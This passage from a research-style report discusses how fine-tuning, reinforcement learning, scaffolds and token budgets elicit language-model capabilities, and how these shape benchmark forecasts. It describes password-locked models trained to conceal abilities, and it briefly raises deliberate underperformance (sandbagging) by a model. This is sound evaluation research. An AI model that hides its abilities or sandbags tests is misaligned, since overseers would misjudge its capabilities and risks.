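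One of the paper's toy cases represents elicitation. Suppose a model already has eight rules that might fit a task, treats them as equally likely, and gets a different answer from each on the first question. The right answer has a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes three bits. That answer also identifies the right rule, so every later answer takes zero bits. The EDL is 3 − 0 = 3 bits, no matter how many more examples follow.

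The result is different when fine-tuning teaches the model new facts. Suppose the task instead covers 100 unrelated facts, each with eight possible answers, and each question asks about one fact chosen at random. Encoding the answer takes three bits the first time a fact comes up and none after that. The table shows the expected EDL per example in the two cases.

| Training examples | One of eight known rules | 100 unrelated facts |
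|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 10 | 0.3 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 180 | 0.017 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.003 bits | 0.30 bits |

The figure falls from the start for the known rules because only the first example is informative. With the unrelated facts, a model that has seen ten examples still fails on about nine in ten new questions, so it has learned little that generalizes. The figure rises until the model has seen most of the facts, then falls as examples repeat. The total is 3 bits for the rule and about 300 for the facts. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign of elicitation and an early rise as a sign of teaching.

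*Bits That Count* reports that real models show both patterns, teaching and elicitation. In one experiment, a model first learned a skill that the target task required, such as multiplication. Learning the task then took 10 to 100 times less information, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. The paper also found that a few bits from a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

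*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many weights fine-tuning may change, rather than how much data it uses. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny share of a model with billions of weights, closed 95% of it. Some of the early gain may come from learning how to present an answer, an effect Donoway and colleagues warn about. They recommend scoring only the answer itself.

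EDL has other limits. It depends on the training method, so comparisons are fair only if the method stays the same. A simple new ability might also take few bits to learn, so a low EDL shows that an ability was easy for the model to learn but not that the model already had it. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, so it can't yet settle the argument over reinforcement learning.

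### Experiments with planted abilities

A method of elicitation is hard to judge when nobody knows which abilities a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding known abilities in models. They trained models of about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with a billion weights. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining errors in programs, and answering multiple-choice questions.

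A few good demonstrations were usually enough to restore the hidden performance. On tasks that required a long answer, a single demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because each answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations from one field also helped in others. When the researchers had locked both coding and mathematics, demonstrations from one restored performance in the other, even if the two had different passwords.

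Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can demonstrate a good answer but a program can check one. In one version, they had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model was imitating such a weak one that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

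These abilities may have been unusually easy to recover because the researchers had trained the strong behaviour into the model and then hidden it with a little further training. To check this, they trained tiny models with the lock from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, though still not much. An ability that arises naturally may also be less prominent in a model than one researchers have just trained into it.

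Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to reach in *The Elicitation Game*. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on a chosen task unless the password is present. They compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which adds a calculated signal to the model's internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both types of model, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques helped, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

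### Why fine-tuning can miss an ability

When fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, poor demonstrations are one common cause. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their password-locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. This problem is most serious when the model being tested is more capable than the people or models available to demonstrate the ability. Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, for example, used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, which Greenblatt and colleagues say weakens the conclusions one can draw.

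Fine-tuning on good demonstrations may still not bring out a model's full ability. When the task was to explain errors in code, the locked model reached its best performance after training on the original strong model's answers but never after training on reference answers, probably because it couldn't imitate their style well. Evaluators testing an ability that nobody deliberately hid have no such ideal source, so they may need to try several kinds of demonstrations.

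An evaluator may also have too few examples, or examples from the wrong field. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations on tasks they had never locked did little to unlock the others. Training settings matter too. The researchers got the best results by training on the same examples many times, and they struggled to get PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to work at all. An evaluator who tried only PPO might have concluded that the ability was missing.

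A model might also underperform deliberately. In that case, neither a low score nor a failed attempt at fine-tuning would be good evidence that it lacks an ability.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen what a model can do?

Researchers argue most about this question when it concerns the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a program can check the answers. Some think it teaches models new ways of reasoning. Others think it only "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

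Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models many attempts at each problem. If a base model can solve the same problems as the trained model with enough attempts, training has made it more reliable without extending the range of problems it can solve. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

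| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely as the base model to succeed on the first attempt, but it solved fewer problems overall. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding and visual reasoning, in models with up to 32 billion weights. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 with many attempts. A reinforcement-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

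Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems whose answers the model could guess and read the reasoning behind the rarest remaining successes. The base model produced at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases. Guessing is much less of a concern in the coding results.

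Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. A distilled version of a 7B model solved more problems than its base model, whether they were given few attempts or many. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning of the time did not. They left open whether reinforcement learning could do so with longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment.

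#### Longer training runs

Nvidia reported a much longer run in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and following instructions. Long runs often stall because the model settles on a narrow set of answers. To prevent this, Nvidia encouraged varied attempts and penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. Nvidia periodically replaced that copy with a newer version so that the model could keep improving. First-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

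Sharpening could also produce gains this large in first-attempt accuracy. A related Nvidia paper, *ProRL* (2025), offers more direct evidence. It reports that the trained model could solve some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. But the starting model had already learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and reinforcement learning may have built on what it gained from them.

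#### The 2026 evidence

The effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend on when it starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to partly pre-trained models, and performance improved with both one attempt and 32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it produced the large gain at 32 attempts, and reinforcement learning then slightly reduced that gain. So a study that follows this usual order may find that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, because fine-tuning has already widened the model's range.

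Two November studies favour sharpening, but neither is strong evidence for it. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a billion-weight model through 13 stages of training. Its first-attempt accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta emphasise how much the model could already solve, but by Yue and colleagues' measure, the range of problems it solved grew slightly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that a 14B base model overtook its trained version at 64 attempts, but the test had only 30 problems, so each one changed the score by more than three points.

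Researchers have also looked inside models, with mixed results. Bangera and Gupta trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning errors from a model's internal activity, and the classifiers did no better after the model went through reinforcement learning than before. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and interpreted them as new reasoning behaviour. The two results may be compatible, since a model can acquire a new way to plan without getting better at representing mistakes.

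*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) looked for 60 low-level skills in the work of agents that use a computer's command line. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare, and skills that had appeared together usually still did, with a correlation of 0.83. The paper concludes that training mainly changed how agents select and combine existing skills. But a new combination of old skills can be a new ability, as long multiplication is for someone who can already add and multiply.

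### When reinforcement learning has something to build on

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. Qu distinguishes between being able to carry out each step of a task and being able to produce a complete solution at least occasionally. If a model can do both, reinforcement learning should make it succeed more often. If it can do each step but almost never puts them together, it must learn to combine them. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first.

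Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in turn to 41827 gives 18274 and then 48274. Qu used supervised fine-tuning to control which operations and combinations each model saw, then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems that combined the operations.

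| Supervised training | One attempt, before and after reinforcement learning | 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The second model could perform either operation perfectly, yet reinforcement learning didn't teach it to combine them. After 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning greatly extended the range of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts. After 300 examples, most of the gain was in first-attempt accuracy, as the sharpening view predicts. Results from the same method can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on what the model has already learned.

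Reinforcement learning can build on a very small number of successes. Google's Gemma-3-1B also solved none of the test problems after learning the two operations separately, but reinforcement learning raised its first-attempt score to 47.6%. Qu later found that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. An evaluator who saw only the test score of zero would have underestimated how much the model could improve.

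Training needs some successes because of how GRPO, a common algorithm, learns. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the spread of the rewards plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of 16 attempts will contain no successes about 98% of the time.

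Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way around this. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find problems it could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these problems before starting reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion weights, the share of competition problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 percentage points.

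The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that a stronger model's solutions can extend a model's range. But it shows that models may need little outside help. A few dozen solutions are far fewer than a typical distillation dataset contains, so the models probably already had much of what they needed. Partial credit can also help. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned problems they had never solved, once they were rewarded for partial progress.

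All these experiments used small models, and most used mathematics or artificial tasks. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as open. The evidence fits Qu's account better than either extreme, because reinforcement learning can do more than repeat a base model's best answers but usually needs some success to start from. Outsiders can't easily run the same comparison on leading models, because most of their developers release neither the base model nor the details of its training.

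### Fine-tuning an open model to estimate the worst case

The origin of an ability matters even less when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning and gave the model tools, then compared it with other open and closed models.

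The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have raised biological capabilities slightly but didn't substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The study counted any ability that fine-tuning produced, whether or not the original model already had it in hidden form. Its conclusion covers only the methods OpenAI tried, but people can keep improving a model for years after release.

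Most evaluations involve less work than fine-tuning a model for a particular dangerous task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* contrasts such fine-tuning with prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Prompting is more convenient because developers can use the same model to test many abilities. But it may miss an ability that a little training on the task would bring out, as the experiments with planted abilities show.

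### The cost of reaching an ability

For a forecaster, the resources needed to use an ability matter more than whether it was latent before fine-tuning. These include data, computing, skilled work and a way to recognise a right answer. Without an easy way to check answers, a trained model that solves 28% of problems in one attempt may be more useful than a base model that solves 69% in 256 attempts, even if training didn't enable it to solve any new problems.

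Eliciting an ability often takes fewer resources than teaching one, and EDL is useful to forecasters mainly because it measures part of that difference. If one demonstration can unlock an ability, the need to unlock it gives almost no protection against misuse, while an ability that takes thousands of expert examples is out of reach for many people. But knowing whether an ability is elicited or taught isn't a reliable way to predict the resources required. Even if Nvidia's long run mostly sharpened what its model could already do, it took 16,000 GPU-hours, or about $32,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A user can give a model a fact it never learned with one sentence in the prompt.

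## How do these gains throw off forecasts based on scores?

People often forecast AI progress by extending the trend in past models' scores. Those scores leave out gains from any enhancements the testers didn't try, so the forecasts leave them out too. How far this throws off a forecast depends on whether the missing gains stay the same size as models improve.

### How a score forecast is built

A forecaster chooses an input, such as release date or training compute, that they know for past models and can guess for future ones. They then fit a curve to the past models' scores and extend it.

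Percentage scores can't go above 100, so forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The usual formula is σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the input, scaled and shifted to fit the data.

Time horizons have no such ceiling. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to how long a task takes a human expert. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. METR then fits a trend to the horizons of successive models. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR doesn't use an S-shaped trend because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would change the estimated ceiling a lot.

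An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, *D*. If the horizon is *H* today, the forecast for *m* months from now is *H* × 2^(*m*/*D*).

### Late forecasts and wrong slopes

If weak testing always makes a model's time horizon look half as long as it could be, the measured trend still rises at the right speed but reaches any given horizon one doubling time late. More generally, if testing understates the horizon by a factor of *k* and the doubling time is *D* months, the delay is *D* × log₂ *k* months. A forecaster who learns *k* can easily correct this constant error by shifting the whole curve.

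A shortfall that grows over time distorts forecasts more than a constant one. If testing understated last year's models by a factor of two and this year's by a factor of four, the measured trend is too low and also rises too slowly. Shifting the curve up to match today's models doesn't fix its slope, so the forecast gets worse the further ahead it extends.

The same shortfall in ability can lower a percentage score by many points in the middle of the scale but by very few near 0 or 100, so a constant gap in points does not mean a constant gap in ability.

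#### An example with two token budgets

AISI's July 2026 figures show both errors. On a set of narrow cyber tasks, the 80% time horizon at the frontier was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 2 hours to 14 takes about 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7), or about 13 months. Someone who relied on the small-budget trend would therefore expect models to reach a 14-hour horizon more than a year later than they could with more tokens.

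Moving the forecast forward by 13 months would correct the shortfall only if it were steady. But AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, they would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one. The table extends both trends by a year.

| | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens | Delay in the small-budget forecast |
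|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 hours | 14 hours | 13 months |
| A year later | 12 hours | 240 hours | 20 months |

This is only an illustration. The 4.7 months covers a longer period than the 60%, and few frontier models come out in a year, so the slope is uncertain. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and 240 hours, or six working weeks, is far above that limit. Still, the direction of the error follows from AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large budgets. For one recent model, the larger budget raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

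The 50-million-token trend may also understate what models can do, since the latest ones did better still with more than 100 million tokens. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

The right budget depends on the forecast. A small budget may be appropriate for predicting what cheap everyday agents will do, though a limit fixed in tokens becomes outdated as prices fall and users can afford more of them. Forecasting the worst attack a well-funded group could carry out requires a large budget.

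### The MATH forecast of 2021

Enhancements threw off forecasts even before reasoning models existed. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best future scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% by the end of June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast.

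A larger base model explains little of the surprise. Minerva's base model, PaLM, scored 8.8%, below the forecast. Fine-tuning on scientific and mathematical text raised the score to 33.6%, and a majority vote among many answers raised it to 50.3%. Someone who had predicted PaLM's score exactly would still have missed Minerva's by more than 40 points. The forecasters relied on judgement as well as past scores, so a badly fitted curve doesn't fully explain the miss. But none of the past scores available to them came from a model that combined this kind of fine-tuning with majority voting.

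### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. In the same paper, they took a more systematic approach to forecasting. They wanted to predict the best score any model would have reached by a given date, because the leading models are the most likely to bring new risks.

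#### Six ways to make the prediction

They compared six methods. Two of them fit an S-shaped curve directly from an input, either training compute or release date, to the benchmark score. The other four go through a measure of general ability, *z*:

*z* = *c* × input + *d*

score = σ(*e* × *z* + *f*)

The letters *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* are constants fitted to the data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning models that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. They fitted the S-shaped curve to all the models, assuming that general ability translates into benchmark scores in the same way for every model.

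They tried two measures of general ability. One was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The other was PC-1, the single number that best summarises how models differ across many benchmarks. Earlier researchers had found that it accounts for around 80% of the variation in scores. With such a measure, forecasters can estimate the overall trend using data from many models, even if few of them have been tested on the benchmark in question.

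To compare the methods, Pimpale and colleagues used backtesting, which means hiding the later data and trying to predict it from the earlier data. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error for frontier models over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

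| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date and PC-1 gave the best predictions, but PC-1 requires results from a set of benchmarks, and frontier models often lack some of those results. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used release date and Elo, which are public for almost all frontier models. The backtest is weak support for a year-ahead forecast because some of its test periods lasted only two months and included few frontier models.

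#### A simple scaffold and the best one

They then made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. For the lower level, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the higher level, they added results that other teams had posted on public leaderboards, often with scaffolds built for the benchmark.

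The choice of scaffold moved the forecast for SWE-bench Verified by almost two years. Pimpale and colleagues expected a model to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best scaffolds (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) and in January 2028 with the simple one. The gap was smaller on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges from hacking competitions. They expected 90% there in December 2026 with the best scaffolds and June 2027 with the simple one. They suggested that few people had yet tried hard to raise Cybench scores, so the best public results were not much better than their own.

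They also made a single forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which human experts score 1. They expected models to score 0.73 in January 2026 and to match the experts around December 2026, but the 95% interval for matching them ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

#### What models actually scored

These are the forecasts for January 2026 and the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

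| Benchmark and scaffold | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, simple scaffold | 55% | 82% (Anthropic's own setup) |
| Cybench, best scaffold | 66% | 82% (Anthropic's own setup) |

The forecast for the best scaffold on SWE-bench Verified was 6 points higher than the actual best score of 80.9%. That score comes from Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) still listed it as the best in late February.

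The forecast for the simple scaffold was 23 points too low. The 76.8% comes from runs that the benchmark's maintainers published in February, as Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Each model had the same instructions and the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The maintainers describe it as a plain ReAct loop with only a command line, so it offered fewer tools than the scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used.

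The simple scaffold did so well because the models inside it had changed. By 2026, reasoning models did unprompted much of what the best 2024 scaffolds were built to do, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran with its reasoning set to high. Pimpale and colleagues had said that their method might be too conservative because it ignored reasoning models and extra inference compute.

The shortfall from using a simple scaffold had also shrunk, from about 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4 for Claude Opus 4.5, if one treats Anthropic's score as that model's best. When a shortfall shrinks, scores in the simple scaffold rise faster than the models' best performance. The forecast had combined a large shortfall from 2024 with a slope that did not account for it shrinking.

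By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent. The simple-scaffold forecast of 90% by January 2028 was therefore at least 16 months too late. The best-scaffold forecast of March 2026 looks much more accurate. The top score was still 80.9% shortly before that date, but models passed 90% well within the forecast's interval.

#### The larger miss on Cybench

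Both Cybench forecasts were far too low. Claude Opus 4.5 solved an average of 82% of the challenges with one attempt at each, 16 points above the forecast for the best scaffolds. Anthropic left out one of the 40 challenges, but counting it as a failure would lower the score only to 80%. The setup had a code editor, a terminal and standard security-testing tools, which made it closer to the simple scaffold than to one designed for the benchmark. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and the conditions did not match exactly.

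Claude Opus 4.6, available by February 2026, scored 100% on a subset of 35 challenges. Even if it had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full set. The forecast had given December 2026 as the most likely date for reaching 90%, with an interval that did not begin until April.

Cybersecurity scores at the start of 2025 understated what models could soon do, because repeated attempts helped a great deal and developers began to train models for security work. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% of 37 Cybench challenges when it had ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% about seven months later. A small team at Anthropic had worked to improve Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and fix security flaws, and the model did better with one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten.

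The best public score is an unreliable guide, and the contrast between Cybench and SWE-bench Verified suggests why. Many teams had competed on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, so its leaderboard reflected a great deal of elicitation. The best public scores on Cybench came from much less effort, and a curve fitted to them had most of the shortfall of the simple-scaffold curve.

### When a trend already includes past enhancements

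Forecasters can reasonably argue that the trend in past scores already accounts for enhancements. Better prompts, tools and scaffolds have been arriving for years. If each past score reflects the best techniques of its time, the slope of the trend includes the gains from them, and a separate allowance for future enhancements would count them twice.

The reply works if testers keep up with new techniques and those techniques keep arriving at about the same rate. METR tries to keep up. For each new model, it uses a small set of practice tasks to choose among scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and afterwards checks whether the token budget was large enough. METR's trend therefore includes much of the improvement in scaffolds and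 some of the benefit of larger budgets. A forecaster who extends that trend needs a smaller correction than one who extends scores from a fixed, weak setup.

The forecast for the best scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified also supports the reply. It was off by 6 points, compared with 23 for the simple scaffold, even though Pimpale and colleagues made no separate allowance for future techniques.

However, the reply fails when testing conditions stay fixed while models get better at using more generous ones, as with AISI's trend at 2.5 million tokens. The small budget had lowered earlier models' scores only a little, so no amount of past data at that budget would have shown how much it would lower later models' scores.

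Extrapolating a trend in scores also fails when a new kind of enhancement arrives. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through pre-training, and a slope from that period can't include the contribution of reasoning training. A trend fitted today includes it, but extrapolating that trend assumes that equally valuable enhancements will keep arriving. The forecast could be too high if developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as quickly as they did when they were spending almost nothing on it.

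Leaderboards can also mislead forecasters because older models have had more time to accumulate improvements. Outside teams had months to build scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a model released last week may have only its developer's score. A curve through each model's best score to date therefore rises too slowly. Forecasters can avoid this by using the scores that each model had at the same age, such as three months after release.

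A trend in the best scores may accurately predict next year's best score because it reflects gains from both new models and new techniques. But it won't show how much new techniques alone will improve a model that somebody has already downloaded.

#### Changing the scaffold partway through

Testers can also distort a trend if they test old models with an old scaffold and new models with a better one, because the improvement in the scaffold then looks like progress in the models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that an upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph. SWE-bench also warns that results from the first and second versions of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because the second changed how models issue commands.

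Keeping the scaffold the same doesn't always help. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI models in Codex and in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line. GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 scored only 4 points higher. A forecaster who used Terminus-2 for both models would have measured 21 points more progress than one who used Codex for both. The smaller GPT-5.4 models still gained 12 to 15 points from Codex, so release date alone doesn't explain the difference.

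The growing shortfall in AISI's tests is compatible with the shrinking one here. AISI varied the token budget, and newer models can make use of more tokens. On the two software benchmarks, the scaffold varied, and newer models can increasingly do without help what once required an elaborate scaffold. A forecaster therefore has to identify which enhancement the scores leave out before deciding whether a trend is too flat or too steep.

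### What academic papers tested

Forecasters who collect scores from academic papers face another problem, because many researchers test models that other models have already surpassed. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured how common this is. They used a language model to sort through 112,303 records from a publication database and identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. The figures below come from the September 2026 version of the audit.

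#### Older and weaker models

Gringras and Salahshoor compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one available at the time of testing. Across the 12,668 papers where they could do this, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

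Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the audit usually assumes they took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if they took place a year earlier. Among the 746 papers that state the date and whose models have an ECI score, it is 3.52. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers give the date far more often than coding researchers, but their gap is small enough to make the audit's median of 10.45 a rough estimate. The evidence that a gap exists is much firmer, because the gap remains positive under every assumption that Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

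Vague model names add to the uncertainty. The main analysis treats "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo when a paper gives no version. Inferring the version from the date instead lowers the median gap to 9.01.

Some researchers also choose a weaker model when a better one from the same family is available. In 4,014 papers, the developer had released a stronger model from the same family within 90 days of the tested one, and the median difference was 12.63 points. More than half of these cases involve GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which would put the pair outside the 90-day limit and lower the median to 8.54 points.

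The overall gap grew by about 4 points a year, so a forecaster who plotted scores by publication date would get both the level and the slope wrong. A simple remedy is to plot each score by the model's release date, since an old model's score is still a valid data point for when the model was new.

After allowing for field and year, the audit found that papers with negative conclusions about AI tested models about as close to the frontier as papers with positive ones. It found no evidence that researchers who want to show that AI is bad at something choose old models.

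#### Undisclosed settings

Release dates can't correct for missing information about how researchers tested a model. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of 4,766 papers. Of those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 5.6% of the papers to which the question applied reported whether the model had tools. Just 1.2% reported every setting that applied to their model.

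Some of these papers may have tested models very well but left settings out of their descriptions. Without those settings, a forecaster can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the setup, or whether a higher score in a later paper comes from a better model or a better setup.

To illustrate how much evaluation settings might matter, the audit starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine successive downgrades, including less reasoning, fewer tools and a simpler scaffold. The final score is 9.9%. This drop shouldn't be used to estimate the typical loss, because six of the nine steps are interpolated from other comparisons. The three measured steps also switch to an older model, so they mix the effect of the settings with ordinary progress between models.

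### Scores that are too high

Some errors make forecasts of AI capabilities too high. A model's training data may have included a benchmark's problems and answers, which is called contamination. The model then scores higher without being better at new problems of the same kind.

Models are especially likely to have seen SWE-bench Verified's problems and solutions in training, because both come from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some of them. In another test, GPT-5.2 correctly guessed that the hidden tests would require an option missing from the problem description. Its reasoning showed that it remembered the option from notes on a later version of the software.

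The benchmark's faulty tests produce the opposite error. Of the 500 problems, OpenAI had engineers review 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of those. Some tests required a function name that the problem description did not give, and others checked for features it did not ask for. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, but OpenAI's result implies that at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, were extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description alone.

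A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would therefore score about 84%. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faulty tests, rather than a slowdown in AI progress, may explain the small gain. The 84% limit also makes the forecast of 87% look less mistaken, since Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could rise to 100%.

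The later scores are suspicious for the same reason. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones, unless someone had repaired the tests. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements, but it had probably also memorized some of the original fixes. If so, a forecaster who extended the rise from 80.9% to 97% would be projecting contamination along with ability.

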